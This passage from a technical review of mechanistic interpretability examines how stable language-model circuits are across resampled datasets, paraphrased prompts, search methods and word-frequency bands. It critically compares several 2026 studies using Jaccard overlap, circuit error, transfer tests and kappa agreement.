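| 12 | 20 | 7.2 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 32,491 | 7,879 | 0.33 |

The second row is a four-token set in the running example. The last row uses the size of the circuit that Elimadi's ordinarily trained model needed to reach 95%, so two such circuits would score 0.33 by chance alone. A simple correction is (J − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance value. With this correction, the two sets of five score 0.41 and the two sets of 12 score 0.

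Random sets are a low standard, however, because some components, such as the last MLP blocks, probably receive high scores on almost any prompt. A better baseline is the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task in the same model. If that overlap is 0.4, an index of 0.5 between two paraphrases is only weak evidence that the shared components are specific to the task.

### How much an edge's effect varies

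*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) contains the most thorough test of circuit stability so far, and treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. The researcher scores every edge on each prompt, averages each edge's scores over a dataset, and selects the set of edges whose averages pass a cut-off. Variation can enter at each step.

They first measured the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, without gradient estimates. They patched every edge separately on every prompt, inserting its value from the corrupted prompt into the original run. With two runs per edge, this takes almost 65,000 runs per prompt, so they did it only for this model and two tasks. The tasks were the indirect-object task and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a range of years and the second year has to be later than the first.

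The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. Because the effect on any one pair of prompts is exact, this variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters on different prompts. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Both were generally smaller than for the exact effects, but the mean shrank more.

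An average over many prompts is still useful despite variation of this size. Over 100 prompts, an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But the selection of edges becomes unreliable when the cut-off falls between edges with similar averages. Suppose two edges vary independently, with true mean effects of 0.21 and 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10 each. In a sample of 100 prompts, the weaker edge will have the higher average about 24% of the time. If the standard deviations are 0.20, as they might be with gradient estimates, this rises to 36%. A circuit that can include only one of the two will therefore often include the weaker one, although swapping them would hardly change the circuit's output.

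### Resampled, new and paraphrased datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested how this variation affects circuits by changing the dataset in three ways and repeating the whole search each time. They used EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching, on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

1. In bootstrap resampling, they drew prompts at random from the original dataset and put each one back after drawing it, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They made 100 datasets this way.
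2. For new datasets, they generated further prompts for the same task.
3. For paraphrases, they reworded the prompts.

The mean Jaccard index between the edges of two circuits was 0.561 under bootstrap resampling, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases. For circuits of equal size, these values correspond to sharing about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges.

The averages don't all cover the same tasks, because the prompts for the third task, subject-verb agreement, were too simple to paraphrase. In that task, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Without it, the three averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The following table gives the separate results. Its last two columns show the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

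| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama with instruction training | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama with instruction training | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
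| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama with instruction training | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Strangely, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. Méloux and his co-authors take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while the choice of individual edges is sensitive to sampling. But new prompts also bring sampling variation, and a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample. Resampling alone is also a poor explanation for the circuit errors, since the error for Llama on the indirect-object task was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. The two conditions probably differed in some other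 way, perhaps in the number of prompts, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 may not measure the difference between resampling prompts and generating new ones.

The errors also limit what we can conclude about sufficient sets from the Llama results. A circuit with an error of 0.66 gives the model's answer on only about a third of the prompts, so it isn't sufficient in any useful sense, and its instability shows only that the search failed in different ways. Only four of the eight bootstrap rows have errors below 0.25, and in these the index ranges from 0.33 to 1.00. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is puzzling because the reported KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's is 0, which would mean identical outputs, yet the two disagree on 8% of prompts.

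Méloux and his co-authors observe that the circuits were less stable in the larger models. The evidence that size affects stability is weak, because they compared GPT-2 small with two versions of one Llama model, and the Llama circuits were usually less faithful as well. In GPT-2 small, the values of the index sometimes formed separate groups. Such groups would appear if the search switched between a few distinct circuits, but the researchers note that a handful of edges near the cut-off could also produce them.

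### Changing the method on a fixed dataset

A circuit can also change when the researcher estimates or combines the scores differently. Méloux and his co-authors ran seven configurations on the instruction-trained Llama and compared each result with the median circuit, the one most similar to the others. On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges. The number of shared edges in the table is calculated from the circuit sizes and the index.

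| Configuration | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, summed scores, mean replacement (the median circuit) | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, summed scores, corrupted-prompt replacement | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Slope averaged over the clean and corrupted ends only | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Plain edge attribution patching | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
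| EAP-IG, separate mean for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| EAP-IG along internal activations | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, median scores, corrupted-prompt replacement | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

In the second row, all 16 edges belong to the median circuit, so the index of 0.57 reflects only the difference in size. The circuits in the last two rows differ from the median circuit in more than size. Only three of the ten edges in the last row's circuit are in the median circuit, yet the two circuits have almost the same error. They may be two different sets that are both nearly sufficient. But six very different circuits have errors of 0.19 or 0.20, so an empty circuit might do about as well, in which case none of these edges would explain much.

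On the indirect-object task, the median circuit had six edges. A nine-edge circuit from another configuration shared only one of them, for an index of 0.07. All the circuits on this task had errors of at least 0.69, so they are evidence about the methods rather than the model.

Circuits were more consistent in a larger comparison in GPT-2 small, which varied both the data and the method on the Greater-Than task to produce 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, was in 92% of the circuits, but only four edges in the published ranking were in more than 80%. The circuits were thus confined to a small part of the network but differed in which of its edges they included.

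The corrupted prompt is another source of variation. Méloux and his co-authors corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, and the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Across strengths from 0.01 to 5, the Jaccard index varied most around 0.2. This matches Zhang and Nanda's earlier finding that corrupting prompts with noise leads to different heads being identified than swapping names does.

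### A minimum standard for stability

Méloux and his co-authors tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of task and model above, only GPT-2 small on agreement passes. The next highest mean is 0.69.

A single threshold is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If one edge in a seven-edge circuit is replaced, the index falls to 6/8, or 0.75, and the circuit fails, but a 100-edge circuit can have 11 edges replaced and still pass. For the smallest sets, researchers should report the number of changed members as well as the index.

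The index also gives every edge the same weight. For example, two circuits might share ten edges that carry 95% of the effect in each, while each has ten edges of its own that carry the other 5%. Their Jaccard index would be 10/30, or 0.33. Weighted by effect, the overlap would be 95/(95 + 5 + 5), or 0.90. Méloux and his co-authors acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

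The researchers also acknowledge that all the circuits come from edge attribution patching and its variants, and that all three tasks have simple rules. They expect similar problems with other methods, since any method that averages varying scores and then applies a cut-off can turn small fluctuations into different sets. They add that some of the instability could disappear with more prompts or better estimates, so it doesn't prove that the model has several equally good circuits.

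### One circuit per prompt

An average over a dataset can hide systematic differences between its prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore found a separate circuit for every prompt and then looked for groups among them. Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends where it does, and it needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

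An attention head computes how strongly one token attends to another by combining the residual streams at the two positions with a fixed matrix. The matrix splits into pairs of directions, 64 for each head in GPT-2 small, and the attention score is a sum with one term for each pair. An earlier component influences the head by writing along some of these directions, and what it writes along one direction is called a signal. ACC++ then works backwards from the answer.

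1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit under study, and take a head that attends from one token to another.
2. List every signal that reaches the head, and estimate with integrated gradients how much each one raises the attention weight.
3. Remove the strongest signals one after another until the attention weight falls below a cut-off. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
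4. Repeat this for the heads that sent those signals, until there is no attention left to explain.

Step 3 tests by removal, so the result is not a sufficient set in the sense used here and has no value for share recovered. The circuits also leave out whatever caused an MLP block to send a signal. But the method is the same for every prompt and involves no random sampling, which makes comparisons between prompts cleaner.

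Franco and his co-authors wrote 15 versions of the indirect-object sentence. Each version came in two orders, with either the repeated name first, as in the running example, or the answer first. They used 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in all, and traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. The circuits averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small, 147 in Pythia-160M and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers then repeatedly merged the closest groups of circuits, using 1 minus the Jaccard index as the distance between two circuits.

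In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording within either group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little consistent division by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups mixed both orders and wordings. Even small models therefore differ in whether paraphrasing the prompt or changing the name order alters the circuit more.

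The researchers compared circuits as sets of components (156 in GPT-2 small), edges into attention heads (10,296) and edges with their directions (658,944). The groups became more distinct at each finer level. The model can therefore use the same heads for two prompts but connect them differently, and send different signals along the connections the two circuits share, so a high Jaccard index for heads doesn't rule out large differences in connections or signals.

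Groups like these may also explain part of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.3 on all prompts with one name order and 0.1 on all prompts with the other. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, its mean effect is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.1, half the mean, even though the effect is constant within each name order. Calculating the variation separately for each order would show how much of it comes from mixing the two.

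### The same head with different inputs

To see how the two groups in GPT-2 small differ, Franco and colleagues compared the signals arriving at the heads in the most typical circuit from each group. Many signals were similar, but head 9 in layer 9, one of the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues identified, received very different signals in the two circuits. At the position from which the head attends, the combined signals had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

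A language model labelled the signals from examples of text in which they were strong. When the answer came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal labelled as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name-copying head responded to that mark. When the answer came first, this mark could not identify it, and the name-copying head received signals with vaguer labels about repeated or parallel structure. This account rests only on a comparison of two typical circuits, and the labels are uncertain. In the researchers' statistical test, the labels fitted better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

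Conversely, different heads may do similar work on different prompts. For one name order, a head in layer 3 received almost the same signals as a head in layer 4 did for the other order. A Jaccard index for heads would count this as two changes. Separate groups can also have much in common. In Pythia-160M, the typical circuits for "working at" and "commuting to" mostly matched head for head, with the expected changes of name and object.

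Franco and his co-authors then tested indirect-object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order, and then by language within each order. The languages shared components, but the signals were partly specific to each language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others.

The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how much their grammars differ and at 0.88 with how distantly related the languages are. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Four languages make only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them, so the researchers rightly call these correlations suggestive. Still, the results show that translating a prompt can keep the same components in the circuit while changing what passes between them.

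### Removing single tokens

All of these circuits come from models with fewer than three billion parameters. For tokens, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from an experiment on GPT-5.2, a much larger commercial model. The experiment's questions came from CLADDER, a program that writes yes-or-no problems about cause and effect from templates. Many of the problems are therefore nearly identical except for the things they mention, which makes them a good test of how the important tokens change with the content.

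In one experiment, researchers chose problems about the overall probability of an event and ran each one 100 times. They then removed each token in turn, restoring it before removing the next, and ran the problem another 100 times for each removal. GPT-5.2 answered one problem correctly every time, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about 0%. On a second problem, almost the same except for the variable names, it was right in only 8% of runs, and removing any one of many tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The researchers also showed similar tests on a sample of 25 problems with a wider range of content.

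On a yes-or-no problem, an accuracy of 0% means that the model reliably gives the opposite answer. If it had only lost evidence and started guessing, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. Removing the word "hard" changed the answer even though the word has no bearing on the calculation, so the model's decision seems not to have depended on the arithmetic alone. The experiment appears to have used the model without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on this type of problem from 75% to 99%, so single tokens may matter less when the model uses it.

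Removing one token tests whether it is necessary, but the result also constrains some sufficient sets. If the answer flips when "hard" is removed, the set of all the other tokens isn't sufficient. A super-sufficient set must stay sufficient whatever tokens are added to it, so it must contain "hard". An ordinary sufficient set might not, because removing more tokens could flip the answer back. If removing the matching token in the second problem doesn't change the model's usual answer, the experiment supports a difference between the two problems' super-sufficient sets. It doesn't show whether their smallest sufficient sets differ.

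Clarke and colleagues also removed much larger parts of the problems. Taking out the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which a formal solution needs, lowered the overall accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities that a solution needs were removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely on superficial patterns in CLADDER's templates.

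The tokens that matter can differ from problem to problem even when average accuracy is stable. If removing tokens turned 10% of answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only two points, although 18% of the answers had changed. To learn whether a set stays the same across prompts, the experimenter has to count the changes on individual problems.

### Features that keep their role

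The matching problem also arises, in another form, with learned features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an attribution graph may contain features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" as well as features for "capital" and "state". If the prompt instead names a city in another state, the place features should change and the "capital" and "state" features should stay. Suppose each prompt has 20 features, 12 from the template and eight from the place. The Jaccard index between the two sets is then 12/28, or 0.43, even if every feature that disappears has an exact counterpart in the other set.

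Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, developed a way to assign such roles in Gemma-2-2B. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five further prompts about them. The researchers then record where each feature is most active on each prompt, and fixed rules sort the features into four roles:

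- detectors for one particular token
- detectors for a family of related tokens
- features that respond diffusely to a relation or context
- features in later layers that promote a particular next word

Features with the same role and the same associated word form a group. The rules leave out features whose role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the prompts.

One prompt is often not enough to tell these roles apart. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 was active only on the final "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it was active on "is", "as" and "the", and most strongly just before the word "capital". The rules therefore classified it as a feature that promotes "capital". This label is imperfect because on one prompt the feature was most active just before "Austin", the name of a capital city.

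Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by transferring features between prompts. In a prompt about one city, they suppressed the features linked to its state and capital and amplified the features found on a prompt about another city. They counted the transfer as successful if the model then produced the capital for the second city. They did the same for books and their authors, companies and their founders, and painters and their first names. One control used random features from the same layers, and another used the features with the highest influence in the graph.

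| Task | Pairs | Grouped features | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The first column of results gives the best outcome for each pair from seven combinations of groups, with the intervention strength also adjusted for each pair. When the researchers always transferred all three groups, for example the city, the state and the capital, the success rates fell to 43.1%, 15.6%, 25.8% and 11.1%, still above both controls. For capitals, authors and founders, the best single combination left out the features for the word that appears in the prompt, such as the city. This makes sense because the old city is still in the prompt, and its features are part of how the model reads it.

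For capitals and authors at least, features found on one prompt often have the expected effect on another. By contrast, Oskin's small sets reproduced their original token in only 7% of new contexts. But Oskin kept a set at its normal values and zeroed the other components at that position, while Birardi and Paulo left the rest of the model running and amplified the transferred features, most often by a factor of about 2.4 or 6.9. Their result shows that the features can push the model towards an answer when amplified, but not that they are sufficient at their usual strength.

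For the Dallas prompt, the researchers also compared their groups with 22 features selected by hand. They transferred each version into prompts about cities in the other 49 states. The automatic groups made the model answer "Austin" in 40 of the 49 cases, and the hand-picked features did so in 38. The automatic method amplified an average of 97 features at a time, while the manual one amplified only four. Even if all four were among the 97, the two sets would have a Jaccard index of 0.04, although they changed the model's answer almost equally often.

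## Whether different sets mean different computations

A search can find different minimal sets for two prompts even when the model handles both the same way, because an input can have several minimal sets. If the model has redundant routes to the answer, the search may return one route on the first prompt and an equivalent one on the second.

A small difference between prompts can change which edges ACDC keeps. In an invented example, edges r and s carry the same information to a name-copying head, and either is enough. ACDC tests edges one at a time, starting with r, and removes an edge if doing so raises the measured error by less than 0.010. On the first prompt, removing r raises the error by 0.009, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep s. On the second prompt, removing r raises the error by 0.011, so ACDC keeps r. Removing s then raises the error by only 0.009, so ACDC removes s. The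 two circuits have no edge in common, although the model does almost the same thing on both prompts.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the inference by changing the prompts without changing the task. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model must predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, defined by how often words occur in the model's training data. For a control condition, they drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. All words were lower case, and every band had the same mix of word lengths.

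They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Five conditions with three prompt samples each gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. They chose each model's pruning cut-off using only the control condition, so differences between bands cannot come from different settings. In the table, accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit ranks the right word first.

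| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had a mean index of 0.37, which corresponds to sharing about 54% of their edges. Two circuits from the same band shared only about 56%, so most of the difference comes from repeating the search on a new sample of prompts. The low overlap between bands is therefore not by itself evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Word frequency does add a small effect, which is statistically reliable in all five models.

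The last two columns show that a circuit found on one band was almost as accurate on the others, although on average about 13% of its edges in Pythia-70M and 46% in Pythia-1.4B differed from those in the other bands' circuits.

The researchers also found that the edges shared by all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions did much better, and in the four models above 70 million parameters they recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost with the stricter selection. One set of edges can therefore serve every band, but it need not be much smaller than the individual circuits. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the sets chosen by this majority rule had 28 to 367 edges, while the circuits averaged 30 to 386.

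Redundancy in these models seems limited to parts of the route. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept every other edge, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. The remaining edges therefore did not contain a second complete route. Edges that appeared in only one condition also achieved nothing alone, and 59% to 84% of them ranked too low by gradient score to fit within the circuit's size. This fits the example of r and s, in which the search must choose between edges close to the cut-off.

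### How strong the evidence for one mechanism is

Some of the supporting tests are weaker than they look. In one, the researchers added a band's "specific" edges to the edges common to all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and 73.3 points on the others. They take this as evidence that even band-specific edges are useful everywhere. But in all five models, the gain on the same band equals the gap between the common edges and the full circuit to two decimal places. The test may therefore have added every edge outside the common ones, including many that several bands share. If so, it repeats the table's comparison of whole circuits.

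Another test replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The replacement worked best in the final layer in three of the five models. By that layer, the residual stream largely contains the finished answer, so the test shows that the models represent the answer in the same form across bands, but they could still compute it differently in each band.

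The researchers did find one effect of word frequency. They read off a provisional prediction after each layer, and this prediction settled later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, than for common words, at 61% to 72%. The circuits reproduced this delay. Two prompts can therefore differ in how the computation proceeds even when the same circuit is sufficient for both.

Failing to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the method could have found them. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it memorised in training. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the later attention heads impaired only copying and removing the later MLP blocks impaired only recall of memorised answers, which confirmed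 that the rules used different parts of the network.

| Comparison in the six models | Jaccard index | Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.79 | almost unchanged |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.21 | 58% |
| Expected from circuit size alone | 0.14 | – |

The answer was scored against the one the other rule would give, so 58% is close to guessing. The method can detect two separate mechanisms, but it may not detect a partial difference in a pretrained model, such as one extra step for rare words.

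Small differences are also hard to measure. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on the original band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The observed advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in every model. The researchers attribute them to the replacement values, because the advantage almost vanished when they used zeros and was not significant when they used means.

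Neither result is convincing. With zeros, the three largest models were close to chance, so there was hardly any performance left to compare. With means, the estimated advantage grew from 1.6 to 6.8 points in Pythia-410M and from 2.8 to 6.9 points in Pythia-1B, but it was not statistically significant because the results also varied more. The study gives good evidence against large differences between bands, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

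The 75 circuits from the agreement experiment also transferred well between bands. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their original band after correction for multiple tests, and the advantage was 1.9 points. Both experiments treat an edge as the same at every token position, so they could miss a difference in where the model uses it.

### Keeping edges or whole components

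The result of a transfer test also depends on what the experimenter keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit, as the earlier sufficiency test for edges does. A source-level test keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit.

The source-level test is therefore easier to pass. For the edges common to all conditions, switching to it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points, from about 12% to about 97%, in Pythia-1.4B, the largest model. The set looked nearly complete there only because the test restored edges that were not in it.

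These figures apply to an incomplete set, so they do not mean that published circuits are generally overrated by this much. The full circuits in the four larger models already had 88% to 96% accuracy in the edge-level test, which leaves room for at most 12 points of inflation.

Source-level testing can hide differences between prompts. Suppose two prompts need different edges from the same early head. A circuit found on the first prompt would fail an edge-level test on the second because it lacks the right edge. It would pass a source-level test, which keeps all of the head's edges. The result would then look like evidence that both prompts use the same computation.

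### Circuits that also differ in function

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. It examines whether a circuit could serve as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For that purpose, two competent analysts examining the same model should reach compatible conclusions.

Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using 15,840 combinations of analysis settings. The settings included the search objective, the replacement values, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success and the required score, and every option came from published software. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

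Two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04.

Circuits that do the same thing should also succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale found that pairs agreed on 60% of prompts about whether the answer was right, but some of this agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

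kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 0 if they actually agree on 82% and 0.5 if they agree on 91%. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.0146, so knowing which prompts one circuit failed on barely helped predict which ones another would fail on. Mahale presents this as the answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, because interchangeable circuits should have related errors.

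The circuits were still not arbitrary. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random sets of edges. This compares only the statements, so it does not show that the circuits did the same thing.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
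| What changes | Frequency of the words in the prompts | Mainly the analyst's settings |
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying, with a second experiment on agreement | Indirect object |
| Search | Mainly ACDC, with one cut-off per model and task | Gradient scores with six objectives |
| Circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% above 70 million parameters | 51% for the smallest circuits, 95% for the largest |
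| Evidence about function | Average accuracy on other prompts | Agreement on each prompt, corrected for chance |

The accuracy of the circuits is probably the most important difference. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges. Circuits of that size agreed with each other on 52% of prompts, and the lowest accuracy for any size was 51%, about what guessing between two names would give. Two sets that perform at chance don't reproduce the behaviour, and their errors will be unrelated whatever the model does. Their kappa therefore can't show whether the model has one mechanism or several.

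The selection rule helps explain why such circuits remained. More than half of the 7,561 came from settings that used comprehensiveness, which usually measures how far the output falls when the set is removed. This tests necessity, and a few important edges can pass it without being sufficient. Only 877 came from settings that used a sufficiency measure.

The search method may matter too. In the copying experiment, gradient scores produced much worse circuits than ACDC at the same size. In models above 70 million parameters, their accuracy was 2% to 15%, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's.

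Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap. Mahale's circuits ranged from ten to 10,000 edges, and a ten-edge circuit can have an index of at most 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one, even if the larger contains the smaller. About 18% of all pairs had one circuit of each of these sizes.

None of this fully removes the objection, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, where accuracy reached 95%. But kappa might be similarly low for the copying circuits. In the four larger models, pairs of those circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Given the accuracies in the first table, they would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the high agreement comes mostly from high accuracy. The two studies may therefore differ less in their data than in what they count as the same function.

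Unrelated errors do not prove that the circuits use different mechanisms, either. The full Pythia models above 70 million parameters solved at least 93% of the copying prompts, so many of a circuit's errors come from pruning. Two circuits could share the same main path but lack different minor edges, and so fail on different prompts. They would be interchangeable for studying average accuracy, but not for explaining a particular answer.

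Mahale's results also provide little evidence about the effect of changing the prompt. Fixing the prompt format reduced the rate of conflicting statements only from 73.2% to 72.3%, and fixing the sample of prompts reduced it only to 73.1%. Fixing the measure of success reduced it to 59.4%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the analysis. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M, which would at least allow a comparison with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on the same model.

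### Similar faithfulness, different components

Two search methods can also produce similarly faithful circuits that seem to have little in common. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many such methods on the same task. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with contextual decomposition on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Contextual decomposition needs no corrupted prompt. It splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and the rest, then follows both through the network.

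Each method had a perfect score on one test of faithfulness and about 0.9 on another. The researchers then compared each method's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Edge attribution patching found nine of those heads, and contextual decomposition found none.

This is weaker evidence for two separate circuits than it seems, because 12 of the 15 components from contextual decomposition were MLP blocks, while the reference list contains only heads. Even if the other three had all been on the list, the method would have found only 20% of the reference heads.

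The sets that passed the faithfulness tests also seem to have been much larger than the 15 components compared. In another of the library's experiments, the same sparsity setting kept 70% of the components. If it did the same here, each method kept about 109 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two sets of that size must share at least 62 components, and both could contain all 15 reference heads.

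The methods also measure different things. Edge attribution patching leaves out components that do the same work on the original and corrupted prompts. Contextual decomposition doesn't use a second prompt for comparison, so it can give a high score to an MLP block that supports the task in general. Their top components may therefore differ because of the methods rather than because there are two ways of solving the task.

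### Running each set on the other prompts

The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to swap the sets between the two prompts, or groups of prompts, A and B.

1. Find a set for A and a set for B with the same method, cut-offs and number of members. Then find a second set for each from another sample of prompts or another search order.
2. Run every set on both A and B, keeping only its own edges. Each prompt needs its own corrupted version. For sets of tokens, keep the words that have the same roles in the new prompt.
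3. Record the share recovered each time. Do the same for control sets of equal size, including random sets and sets that the same search finds for an unrelated task.

The second sets show how much performance varies when the kind of prompt stays the same. If a new set for A and the set for B recover 0.80 and 0.78 on A, there is little evidence that B needs anything different. The following invented results show the main possibilities at θ = 0.8.

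| A's set on A | A's set on B | B's set on A | B's set on B | Control sets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.05 | Either set works for both prompts |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.05 | The prompts need different components |
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.05 | A needs components that B does not |
| 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Almost any set of this size works |

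Comparing sets of equal size matters because a larger set is more likely to include what the other prompt requires. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words kept 3.2% of the edges, and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Circuits from the two rarer frequency bands were 92% accurate on the more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. In the agreement experiment, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, circuits for common words transferred better in four of the five models.

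CircuitKIT summarises transfer by dividing the share recovered on the new task by the share recovered on the original. Readers need both shares to interpret this ratio, because a set that recovers 0.20 on each task also gets a perfect 1.

A successful exchange shows that the original difference between the sets is not evidence of different computations, but it doesn't prove that the model computes the answer in the same way on both prompts. The model might have two complete routes, either of which would work, and rely on a different one each time. The experimenter can check this by removing each set in turn and seeing whether the rest of the network still gives the answer. The same components may also send different signals on the two prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for a name-copying head in GPT-2 small.

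A failed exchange also needs a follow-up, because a very small set may lack one minor edge that matters more on the new prompt. The experimenter can add a few members of the other set and test again. If adding one edge restores most of the output, the two computations probably have a lot in common. If restoring it takes the whole other set, the case for separate mechanisms is much stronger.

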